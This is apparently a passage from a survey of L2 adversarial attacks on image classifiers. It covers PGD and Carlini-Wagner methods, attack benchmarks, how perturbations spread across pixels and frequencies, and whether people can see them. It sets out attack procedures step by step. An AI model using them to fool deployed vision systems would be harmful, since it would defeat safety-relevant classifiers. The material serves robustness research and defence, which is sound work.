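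The theory began with linear and quadratic classifiers, for which Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to deep networks. They asked how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. For a linear classifier, this distance is, with high probability, of the order of √d times the shortest distance to the decision boundary. By calculation, noise of exactly √d times the shortest distance crosses a flat boundary in about 16 per cent of tries, so noise begins to matter at this scale but does not always change the label.

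They also considered an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions but may pick the most damaging combination. The perturbation must then be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one possible with all d directions. When m is 1 per cent of d, this is only about ten times as long.

For a deep network, these results hold if the boundary near the image is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four networks, two for ImageNet and one each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per network. When m was 1 per cent of d, the average length was within 10 per cent of the prediction for all four. Individual results varied most on MNIST, where 1 per cent of d is about eight directions.

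This is weaker support for a single random direction, because the flatness condition becomes stricter as m falls. The paper's curvature estimates satisfied it at m = d/1,000, whereas one direction on ImageNet means m = d/150,528. The paper does show an example in which an ImageNet network mistakes a cauliflower for an artichoke. Random noise has to be clearly visible to cause the error, which the paper attributes to √d being about 400. The worst combination of ten random directions is much harder to see.

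Franceschi and colleagues tested fully random noise on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet photographs. They measured how large the noise had to be before 1.5 per cent of samples changed the label. Their formula predicted this size well for every norm they tried. For L2, it gives about half of √d times the shortest distance to a label change, or roughly 200 times that distance for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. They had fitted the formula's constant on a linear MNIST classifier, so its accuracy on VGG-19 didn't come from tuning it to that network.

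A variation on this experiment, which helps to separate the effect of direction from that of spread, added noise only to nearly white pixels, so the noise was concentrated in some photographs and widespread in others. Across 30,000 photographs, the length of noise needed to change the label in 15 per cent of tries stayed roughly between √d/2 and 2√d times the shortest distance, although it exceeded that range for some photographs with large white areas. Concentrating the random noise didn't make it much stronger. Rounding also behaves like random noise, and most photographs kept their label after quantisation to as little as 3 bits.

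### Following the gradient of a deep network

For a deep network, which has no fixed weight for each pixel, an attacker can instead calculate the gradient g of the loss at the original image. A small enough perturbation δ raises the loss by about g · δ, so within a very small L2 ball of radius ε, the strongest perturbation is still close to εg/‖g‖₂. But the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single long step in the original direction may miss stronger perturbations.

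Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps. In the L2 version, an attacker with budget ε and step length α proceeds as follows:

1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the loss at the current image, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Add αg/‖g‖₂ to the current image. This is the best perturbation of length α for a linear score with gradient g.
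4. Measure the total perturbation δ from x. If ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, multiply every value of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which moves the image to the nearest point of the ball.
5. Set any image value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2, and keep the most damaging image found.

Suppose the four-value attacker has reached δ = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) with ε = 1, and the gradient there has changed to (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8). A step of length 0.5 gives (0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6), which has a length of 1.28. Scaling it back to length 1 gives (0.62, 0.54, 0.31, 0.47). This projection reduces every change by the same factor, so it never reduces a nonzero change to zero. In this example the new gradient also made the changes more even, though a different gradient could have made them less even.

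Step 5 can't move the image out of the ball. The original values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping an out-of-range value to that range brings it closer to its original. Clipping can leave part of the budget unused.

Dividing by ‖g‖₂ in step 3 matters because the gradient's size can vary greatly during the attack. Carlini and Wagner report that for one attack objective, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, roughly half a million times as large. An attacker whose steps were proportional to the raw gradient would hardly move at first and then overshoot.

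How closely real networks follow the linear picture depends on what one measures. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the network's raw score for the target class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations matched the gradient at the original image less and less as they grew, and that some even pointed partly against it. These findings are compatible because the score can be nearly linear along the line to an adversarial example even if the gradient at the original image points in a different direction.

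Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended with very similar losses, but at perturbations that were far apart and nearly at right angles. The experiment used L∞ balls, so it is only indirect evidence about L2. If the result carries over, a photograph has many perturbations of nearly equal strength, and the one an attacker finds depends on where the search starts.

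### Searching for the shortest perturbation

PGD takes the budget as given. The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the shortest L2 perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is the highest raw score of any other class minus the raw score of the target class, or zero if the target is already ahead. The constant c sets how much the search cares about the label compared with the length. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search rushes towards the target and settles for a longer perturbation than necessary.

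To keep values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each altered value as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies in that range, and searches over w. For each value of c, it runs up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method. It uses 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70 per cent of cases on MNIST, this choice of c gave a perturbation within 5 per cent of the best available from any c. Since the search over w can still get stuck, the attack starts it from several random points near the original.

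For the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, each value still changes in exact proportion to its influence. That influence is measured at the point where the perturbation reaches the boundary, rather than at the original image. The shortest line from a point to a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle, so the perturbation lies along the gradient at that boundary point, a fact Franceschi and colleagues use in their analysis. The rule fails for values stuck at 0 or 1 and at corners where several boundaries meet.

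Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images from each dataset and reported the average distances below. DeepFool, an earlier attack, accepts any wrong label, so its results are comparable to those in the column for the easiest label.

| Images | Easiest wrong label | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
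| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

For the easiest label, these averages correspond to RMS changes of 12.4 grey levels on MNIST, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on ImageNet. The networks had no defence, and the distances are well below the customary budgets of 2, 0.5 and 3, although the ImageNet budget applies to smaller pictures. The CIFAR-10 average for the easiest label is probably too low, because the network was only 80 per cent accurate and an image it already mislabels needs no change. If a fifth of the images contributed zeros, the average distance for the rest would be about 0.21.

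The unrounded optimum changes nearly every pixel, but for very short perturbations the saved image may not, because its values are rounded to whole grey levels. After rounding, a perturbation with the ImageNet L2 distance of 0.32 can alter at most about 6,700 of the picture's 268,203 values, or 2.5 per cent (arithmetic). If Carlini and Wagner measured the distances after rounding, their shortest ImageNet perturbations left most values unchanged. At the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.17, the same calculation gives a maximum of 61 per cent of values.

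### Earlier and later attacks

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes 29 attacks, many of them unrelated to L2. L2 attacks developed from L-BFGS (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013), named after its optimisation method, through DeepFool to Carlini and Wagner's attack. L-BFGS used cross-entropy as its loss, which performed worst of the seven objectives Carlini and Wagner compared. The best and worst differed in quality by about a factor of three.

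DeepFool applies the linear solution. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat, calculates the shortest step to a boundary, takes it and repeats until the label changes. For a linear classifier, this step is the difference between two classes' weights, multiplied by the difference between their scores and divided by the squared length of the weight difference. Fawzi and colleagues also give this formula. DeepFool is fast, but it stops at the first adversarial example it finds, without trying to shorten the perturbation.

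*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, an attack that adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately. *AttackBench*, the largest comparison of L2 attacks discussed so far, allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scores 100 per cent if it always matches the shortest perturbation found by any attack in the comparison. For L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN tied for the highest score, 92.9 per cent, with APGD, a version of PGD with an adaptive step length. Two library versions of DeepFool scored 40.6 and 32.3 per cent, and Carlini and Wagner's attack wasn't in the top five. Because APGD needs a fixed L2 budget, the benchmark searched for the smallest one at which it succeeded.

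Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use a related projection, and none takes steps of constant length. Different implementations of the same attack can also score very differently. On ImageNet under L2, one version of APGD scored 95.9 per cent and another 36.2, though *AttackBench* notes that they used different loss functions. A large distance in a published table may therefore reflect a weak attack or a poor implementation rather than a robust network. Since no attack scored 100 per cent, *AttackBench* recommends combining several.

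AutoAttack, which includes two forms of APGD, already does this at a fixed budget, and RobustBench uses it for its rankings. It is probably still the usual test in 2025 and 2026. Researchers who want to estimate the smallest adversarial change for each image probably still use DDN or a similar minimum-norm attack. This is an extrapolation from practice between 2020 and 2024, and a newer method may have become common since. A standard set of attacks may not be enough to test defences designed to hide their gradients, and researchers still need attacks built for the particular defence.

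## How evenly is the change spread in practice?

Papers often describe an L2 attack as spreading its change "across all pixels". This can mean that nearly every value changes, or that every value changes by about the same amount. The proportional rule supports the first reading for almost any classifier, but supports the second only if all values have roughly equal influence. In the four-value example, the best perturbation, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), changes every value, but the change to the first accounts for 64 per cent of the squared budget.

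### A measure of evenness

The *participation ratio* expresses this as a number:

PR = (Σδᵢ²)² / Σδᵢ⁴.

The ratio (Σδᵢ²)²/Σδᵢ⁴, where δᵢ is the change to value i, gives the number of values that effectively share the budget. If k values each change by a and the rest stay the same, the ratio is (ka²)²/(ka⁴) = k. It is therefore 1 when a single value changes and d when all d values change equally. In the four-value example, the squares add up to 1 and the fourth powers to 0.4624, so the ratio is 1/0.4624, or about 2.2 out of 4.

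Gaussian noise is a useful benchmark. If its standard deviation is σ, the average square is σ² and the average fourth power is 3σ⁴, so the ratio is d/3. The table compares Gaussian noise with other perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image (all figures are calculated).

| Perturbation | Participation ratio | Share of d |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes equally | 3,072 | 100% |
| A smooth wave of light and dark stripes | 2,048 | 67% |
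| Gaussian noise | 1,024 | 33% |
| An 8 × 8 patch changes equally | 192 | 6% |
| One value changes | 1 | 0.03% |

Noise that looks like uniform grain still contains changes of very unequal size. The largest tenth account for 44 per cent of the squared budget and the smallest half for 7 per cent. The ratio also ignores where the changes are, so shuffling them leaves it the same. By this measure the striped pattern is more even than noise, although its changes are arranged in regular stripes.

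When a picture is saved, rounding erases some of the changes. For Gaussian noise with an L2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, about 17 per cent of values end up unchanged. A pixel stays the same only if all three of its values do, so the share of unchanged pixels is much smaller, about 0.5 per cent if the colour channels vary independently.

### Typical points and sparse points

Almost all of the L2 ball consists of perturbations that resemble noise, which seems to suggest that changes are spread evenly. One can pick a random point on the L2 sphere by drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and scaling the list to length ε. A typical value then changes by about ε/√d, which is 2.3 grey levels for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 0.5.

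The largest change is only a few times bigger. The chance that a Gaussian number is more than t standard deviations from zero falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among d numbers, the largest is near the point where that chance is 1/d, so t is about √(2 ln d) and

largest change ≈ ε√(2 ln d / d).

For CIFAR-10 this is 4.0 times the RMS change, or about 9 grey levels. For a 224 × 224 photograph with ε = 3 it is just under 10 grey levels. Random points therefore stay far below the 127.5 grey levels that the CIFAR-10 budget allows in a single value.

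The ball also contains sparse perturbations, but they make up a negligible share of its volume. Perturbations that leave even one chosen value exactly unchanged lie in a flat slice with no volume, just as a disc has no volume inside a solid ball. Even if we only require a single value to use at least half of the squared budget, fewer than one random point in 10⁴⁵⁰ on the CIFAR-10 sphere qualifies.

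The volume of the ball can't establish how evenly an attack spreads its change, because an attacker doesn't choose points at random. Random perturbations achieve very little of the possible gain in a linear score, so any strong perturbation is already a very rare exception among the points in the ball.

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, object to L2 because it limits the total size of a change but not where the change falls. They show an image made unrecognisable by a concentrated change with an L2 norm of 356 on the 0-to-255 scale. That is 1.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, nearly three times the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, so the example shows that an L2 limit can allow such a change, but not that the customary budget does.

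### How much of the picture an attack can leave alone

As the four-value example showed, leaving the least influential values unchanged weakens the attack only slightly. The results below are for a whole image, with a linear score whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution. The attacker changes only the most influential values, in proportion to their weights.

| Share of values changed | Share of the maximum gain | Length needed to match the full gain |
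|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.00 × |
| Half | 96% | 1.04 × |
| A quarter | 85% | 1.18 × |
| A tenth | 66% | 1.5 × |
| A hundredth | 29% | 3.4 × |

An attacker can leave half the image unchanged with a perturbation whose L2 norm is only 4 per cent larger. Near the optimum, the L2 norm therefore depends very little on whether the perturbation covers the whole image. The required norm rises steeply only when the attacker leaves nine tenths of the values or more unchanged.

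Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a seemingly better result in the abstract of *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*. On MNIST, they left 47 per cent of pixels unattacked while reducing the L2 norm by 8.1 per cent. Both measures could improve because the baseline was Sign-OPT, an attack that uses only the classifier's answers and has to estimate a good direction from repeated queries. Starting from its output, they set random groups of changes to zero, checked whether the picture still fooled the classifier, and used the results to score how dispensable each change was. They then erased the most dispensable changes.

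If erasing changes shortens a perturbation that still works, the original wasn't the shortest one. Part of what Zhou and colleagues removed was therefore error in the estimated direction. Their other results fit this explanation. As the number of queries rose from 4,000 to 14,000, the untouched share of MNIST pixels fell from 46.9 to 30.3 per cent, and the advantage in median L2 norm shrank from 1.41 against 1.54 to 1.08 against 1.09. On CIFAR-10 the untouched share fell from 33.8 to 7.5 per cent between 4,000 and 12,000 queries. Zhou and colleagues themselves attribute the decline to more accurate gradient estimates. (The 8.1 per cent in the abstract also looks like a slip. Their tables give a reduction of 8.4 per cent in the norm, while 8.1 percentage points is the gain in success rate.)

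*Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (2020) confined changes to 45, 28 or 17 per cent of an image's pixels, either chosen at random or forming a central square or an outer frame. Its results need similar caution, because restricting an attacker can't lower the true minimum L2 norm. If the restricted attack finds a lower norm, the unrestricted attack must have changed the image more than it needed to. For a linear score, the earlier rule for random directions implies that an attack limited to a random 17 per cent of pixels needs a perturbation about 2.4 times as long as the unrestricted minimum.

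Measured participation ratios for L2 attacks seem to be rare. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) give related figures for L1 attacks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. They use ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂² instead of the fourth-power formula, so Gaussian noise scores 0.64d rather than d/3. The median for APGD-L1 was 37 out of 3,072 values on CIFAR-10, where Gaussian noise would score about 1,960, and 215 out of 150,528 on ImageNet, where it would score about 95,800. These attacks therefore concentrate their change heavily, as expected under the L1 rule.

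They then limited the change in any single value to 16 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The attack kept more than 95 per cent of its original success on both, and at equal L1 norm its effective number of values rose to 90 on CIFAR-10 and 1,770 on ImageNet. Keeping that success required a new search under the limit. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the new search succeeded 92 per cent of the time, while clipping the finished perturbations left a success rate of 47 per cent. Standard classifiers evidently have many weaknesses, and the norm an attacker works under largely determines whether the attack uses a few of them heavily or many lightly.

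At the other extreme, a perfectly even change is less effective than one moderately concentrated on important locations. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) fixed the average absolute change and moved more of it to the most important tenth of locations. On ImageNet, attack success rose from 24 to 43 per cent as that tenth's share of the change grew from 10.5 to 24.5 per cent, then dipped to 41 per cent at a share of 25.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 10.2 to 20.6 per cent, then fell to 14.7 per cent with further concentration. Concentrating a fixed amount of absolute change also increases the L2 norm, which may explain part of the improvement.

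### Objects, edges and backgrounds

In photographs, the influential pixel values tend to be on the object. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) compared L-BFGS with the sign-based attack of Goodfellow and colleagues on three ImageNet networks. In their sample pictures, the L-BFGS changes were concentrated on the object, while the sign-based changes covered the image.

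Luo and colleagues also looked through a few hundred examples to estimate when the changes became visible. The L-BFGS changes became visible at an average of about 15 grey levels and a peak of about 100. For the sign-based attack, both figures were about 15, because it changes every value by the same amount. They call these rough estimates and attribute the gap between 15 and 100 to the uneven density of the L-BFGS changes.

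The gap between the average change of 15 and the largest change of 100 is weak evidence that the change is concentrated, because noise spread over the whole image could have produced nearly the same two numbers. In Gaussian noise over a 224 × 224 photograph, the largest change is about six times the average absolute change, and here it is less than seven times. There is also some doubt about which norm the attack used, because Luo and colleagues describe it as optimising the L1 norm, whereas Szegedy and colleagues minimised L2. The low ratio suggests L2. In the ImageNet attacks that Shirian and colleagues measured, a typical peak was more than 3,000 times the average.

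A masking test by Luo and colleagues is more convincing. They calculated a perturbation for the whole image, then applied only the part inside a box around the object or only the part outside it. The part inside the box reduced AlexNet's accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation. The part outside left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the idea with exact object outlines on 200 ImageNet photographs. They averaged perturbations from 270 networks and set every change to plus or minus 0.02, so only the location and sign of the changes could affect the results. Four test networks classified 81.8 per cent of the original pictures correctly. Changing only the object reduced this to 32–37 per cent, depending on the attack, while changing only the background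 reduced it to 61–69 per cent. The objects covered about 45 per cent of the total area, so the object perturbation had the smaller L2 norm even though it reduced accuracy more.

Papers differ on where in the image the changes fall. *FineFool* (2018) reports that gradient-based changes concentrate near the object, especially along its contour. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) claims that most attacks search the whole image plane without regard to its content. The two are compatible if an attack changes values everywhere but makes larger changes on the object. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that on CIFAR-10, an L2 penalty put relatively more of the change on the foreground than a penalty based on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

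Two attacks that penalise the same norm can leave different patterns. In *Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve ran L-BFGS and Carlini and Wagner's attack on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network. Both attacks penalise squared L2 length, and both had an average "perturbation rate" of 5.7 per cent. But the L-BFGS images fooled AlexNet 32 per cent of the time, while the Carlini and Wagner images fooled it 51 per cent of the time. Ozbulak and colleagues found that perturbations focused on the main object transferred to other networks more often.

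Evidence about the finer detail is mostly informal. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes changes that disrupt or strengthen edges, alter texture and exploit dark regions, but says that no controlled experiment tested these patterns. The effect inside a network can also be local. In an example from *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), a targeted PGD attack flipped the network's predictions at particular image locations rather than shifting them all evenly.

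Some of the clearest evidence on L2 comes from universal perturbations, which fool a classifier on many different images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, cut such perturbations into 80 × 80 patches. Patches from an L2 perturbation varied widely in norm, while those from an L∞ perturbation all had similar norms. This is what one would expect from the best perturbations for a linear score under each norm.

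### Coarse patterns and fine grain

A perturbation is also spread across *spatial frequencies*. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are rapid alternations from pixel to pixel. A Fourier transform converts the pixel changes into a list of wave strengths. With the usual scaling, this amounts to a rotation of the space of images, so the L2 norm stays the same. The L2 ball therefore limits fine grain and broad shading equally, and any bias toward one or the other comes from the classifier, the pictures or the attack.

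In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), PGD perturbations against a normally trained CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. This still made them finer-grained than natural images, which have most of their strength at low frequencies. Researchers had widely assumed that adversarial changes were mainly high-frequency, and some built defences around JPEG compression for that reason. But the network was also highly sensitive to single waves with an L2 norm of 4 at all but the lowest frequencies, so removing fine detail would leave many frequencies that an attacker could use.

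The frequencies that do the most damage differ between datasets. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-18 networks, filtered the perturbations by frequency, and added what remained to the images. For normally trained networks, the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their attack used an L∞ budget of 8/255, so the balance may differ under L2. The frequency content of a perturbation also depends on the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the compressed representation of an image generator and produces smooth, low-frequency changes, whereas the pixel-based attacks in its comparison keep more high-frequency content.

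### Why perturbations against robust models resemble objects

A perturbation against a standard network usually looks like noise. Park and colleagues magnified L2 perturbations with a budget of 6, twice the usual ImageNet budget, and describe them as unidentifiable to a person. The pixel changes are still precisely arranged. When the perturbations were shifted by more than eight pixels, they produced the chosen label only 10 per cent of the time, which is chance for ten classes.

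Menn and colleagues found object shapes under this apparent noise. For each photograph, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, made from ten slightly noisy copies for each of 270 networks. The averages showed outlines, such as a shark or a frog, often as a negative of the original that would lower the object's contrast. People shown only the magnified averages for one attack chose the right class out of 20 in 80.7 per cent of cases. A separate network, VGG-16, scored between 38 and 56 per cent on the averages for three attacks, but only about 5 per cent, or chance level, on perturbations from a single network. Each single-network perturbation presumably contained part of the object's shape, obscured by noise specific to that network.

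Adversarial training cleans up the gradient in a similar way within a single network. Since a small L2 attack can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖₂, training on attacked images penalises a long gradient, which standard training doesn't do directly. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Noise in the gradient therefore doesn't raise the loss in standard training, but it does in adversarial training, because it makes the network easier to attack without helping it classify.

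Menn and colleagues also consider two pixels that always have the same value, and a linear classifier whose weights for them must add up to 1. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical answers on natural images, but the gradient has length 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. Training against L2 attacks favours the equal weights. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so this should make the gradient smoother and shift the perturbation towards low frequencies.

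Experiments do show the shift to low frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective*, the perturbations against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a spectrum like that of natural images. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang et al., 2022) also found mainly low-frequency changes, but it found them with L∞ attacks. The argument about equal weights fails for those attacks, because the attacker's gain depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both pairs. Something else must contribute, perhaps that small changes erase fine texture more easily than coarse shapes.

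Relying on low frequencies isn't enough to make a network robust. Huang and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network only on blurred pictures, so it had to rely on coarse information. Its accuracy under attack was 0.05 per cent, compared with 51.7 per cent for the adversarially trained network.

Recent work supports the link between robustness and recognisable structure. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that adversarial training suppresses high-frequency directions that don't correspond to anything people notice.

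This resemblance is limited. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions in which natural images vary with those in which the inputs a network accepts as members of a class vary. For standard networks, the two sets of directions matched no better than chance. The match improved with robustness, but it was only slightly better than chance even for the most robust networks. A gradient can therefore show a recognisable face even when most of the directions the network responds to have little to do with natural images.

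## Why are small L2 changes expected to be hard to see?

The belief that small L2 changes are hard to see combines arithmetic with assumptions about human vision. Papers on attacks tend to give only the conclusion. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If the L2 norm of a perturbation is small, the average change per value is small.
2. Squaring makes large changes expensive, so only a few values can change a lot and the rest can change only slightly.
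3. A slight change spread over the picture is below the eye's contrast threshold at each place.
4. So people don't see the change at all.

The statements about average and large changes follow from arithmetic. A value that changes by t or more uses at least t² of the squared budget ε², so at most (ε/t)² values can change that much. With the usual budgets, at most 40 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by 20 grey levels or more, and at most 1,463 of the 150,528 in an ImageNet photograph, about 1 per cent in each case. On MNIST the limit is 650 of 784 values, so the budget does little to restrict changes of this size.

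Changing even 1 per cent of a photograph's pixels can be conspicuous if they are next to each other. The ImageNet attacker could lighten a square of 22 × 22 pixels, a tenth of the picture's width, by 20 grey levels. Strong attacks normally spread their changes much more widely, though unevenly.

The other two statements are about vision. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that changes too weak to see individually stay invisible when a person looks at all of them together.

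### Contrast and fine detail

The eye responds mainly to contrast, the difference in brightness between neighbouring areas relative to their overall brightness. For a pattern of stripes, contrast is

(Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin),

where Lmax and Lmin are the luminance (physical brightness) of the lightest and darkest parts. The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast that an observer can detect. Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, define sensitivity as 1 divided by this threshold, so someone who can just see stripes of 1 per cent contrast has a sensitivity of 100.

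On a plain mid-grey picture of 224 × 224 pixels, an attacker with an L2 budget of 3 can draw stripes that are alternately 2.0 grey levels lighter and darker than the background. If luminance were proportional to the stored value, the stripes would have a contrast of 1.5 per cent. On an ordinary screen, luminance rises roughly with the 2.2 power of the value, which increases the contrast to about 3.4 per cent. In good light, people can usually detect stripes of medium width at less than 1 per cent contrast, so they would probably see these, even though each value changes by only two grey levels.

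Pixel noise with the same L2 norm is harder to see, because its contrast is divided among patterns of every width and direction. Sensitivity depends strongly on width, which vision scientists measure as spatial frequency, in cycles (light-dark pairs) per degree of the field of view. One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle* describes sensitivity as typically highest at middle frequencies, and *What is visible across the visual field?* lists an exponential decline towards high ones. This decline is probably the best support for the perceptual argument. If a perturbation is mostly fine grain, people may miss contrast that they would notice in broader stripes.

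But how fine the grain looks depends on the monitor's pixel density, the viewing distance and the zoom. On a monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 cm, one degree covers about 40 pixels. The finest possible pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel, has 20 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is low. Enlarging the picture fourfold lowers this to 5 cycles per degree, much closer to the peak. CIFAR-10 pictures would be less than a centimetre wide on that monitor, so people normally enlarge them. Enlarging a picture doesn't change the L2 norm of the stored perturbation.

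Visibility also depends on the attacked network. The Fourier experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that perturbations against adversarially trained networks are mainly low-frequency, so they should generally be easier to see than fine grain of the same norm, unless the shading is so broad that its frequency falls below the range the eye sees best.

According to *What is visible across the visual field?*, people can make out finer patterns in brightness than in colour at the centre of gaze. Raising red, green and blue together changes a pixel's brightness, while raising red and lowering green by the same amount mainly changes its colour. Fine-grained colour changes are therefore likely to be less visible than equally fine brightness changes with the same L2 norm per value changed.

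There is no single contrast threshold to compare with an L2 budget. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted one model to measurements from 18 studies. The model had to include the pattern's fineness, area, colour and flicker, the background's brightness and colour, and the distance from the centre of gaze. Sensitivity also varies between people. In the brightness measurements with individual results for three or more observers, the standard deviation between observers was 2.5 to 3.7 decibels, a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. The measurements used simple patterns on uniform backgrounds, and Ashraf and colleagues note that a model for photographs must also account for masking.

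### How texture hides a change

A pattern is harder to see when similar patterns surround it, an effect called masking. Masking is strongest when the patterns are close in position, fineness and direction. A faint speckle that is visible against a clear sky can disappear in gravel or fur.

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, add noise of the same strength everywhere to a photograph of a person. The noise looks severe on the face and other smooth areas but is barely noticeable in patterned or textured areas. Moving all of the noise from the textured areas to the smooth ones would not change its L2 norm.

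Masking by texture helps hide small L2 changes in richly textured photographs, but much less in pictures with plain areas. An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient also has no particular reason to put the change where texture would hide it. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, suggests that perturbations are easier to notice on sketches because sketches have no background texture. MNIST digits are similar because their backgrounds are plain black, and they also have by far the largest customary budget per value.

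A background pattern has to be strong enough before it hides added contrast, and a faint one can make the addition easier to see. In Meese and Summers (2007), *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold*, observers had to tell which of two brief displays contained added contrast. When the stripes already on the screen were very weak, the addition was easier to detect than on a blank screen, and it became harder only as the existing stripes grew stronger. Vision scientists call the curve of detection threshold against background contrast a "dipper" because it dips before it rises.

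### How weak signals add up

The most doubtful step in the argument is from "invisible at each place" to "invisible". The visual system combines signals from many places, which vision scientists call *pooling* or *summation*. A common formula for it is Minkowski summation:

R = (|r₁|^m + |r₂|^m + … + |r_n|^m)^(1/m).

Here r₁ to r_n are the responses of n detectors, each covering a small part of the image, and R is the overall response. If every detector responds with the same strength r, the overall response is r × n^(1/m). Meese and Summers report that an exponent of m = 4 has often fitted detection experiments well. With m = 4, if a change produces half the response needed for detection in each detector, 16 detectors are enough to reach the threshold, because 16^(1/4) = 2. If it produces a third of the needed response, 81 detectors are required.

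Pooling can be explained without any addition of signals. If 100 independent detectors each have a 1 per cent chance of registering a change, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. But Meese and Summers argue that the visual system does add up contrast over an area. They compared a disc filled with stripes to a disc of the same diameter in which the stripes faded out in a checkerboard pattern. The full disc had twice the total contrast, and in a test with one observer, its threshold was about 5 decibels lower, a factor of 1.8.

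They then added the same two patterns to stripes that were already visible. On average across six observers, the advantage of the full disc levelled off at about 6 decibels, a factor of 2, as the existing stripes became stronger. A seventh observer's advantage fell to about 3 decibels. Pooling therefore continues when other content is visible, as it is in a photograph. Adversarial noise is far less regular than these stripes, though, so the size of the effect may be different.

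Because the eye pools signals across an image, a change that is invisible at every point can still be visible overall, but spreading a change out can still help an attacker hide it. The L2 norm has the same form as Minkowski summation with m = 2. If the eye pooled this way over the whole picture and was equally sensitive to every pattern, all perturbations of the same L2 norm would be equally visible. Meese and Summers found pooling that strong only for their smallest patterns, where quadrupling the area halved the threshold. For medium sizes, halving the threshold took about sixteen times the area, and beyond about eight stripes across, a larger pattern was hardly easier to see. They attribute this levelling-off to the eye's lower sensitivity away from the centre of gaze.

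In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change an 8 × 8 patch by 9.2 grey levels or the whole picture, which has sixteen times the area, by 2.3. If both are in the medium range of sizes, the threshold for the whole picture is half that for the patch, but the change is only a quarter as large, so it is half as strong relative to its threshold. This gives some reason to expect spread-out changes to be less visible than concentrated ones of the same norm, but the advantage is smaller than a pixel-by-pixel comparison suggests, and it doesn't put either change below its threshold.

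### The precedent from engineering

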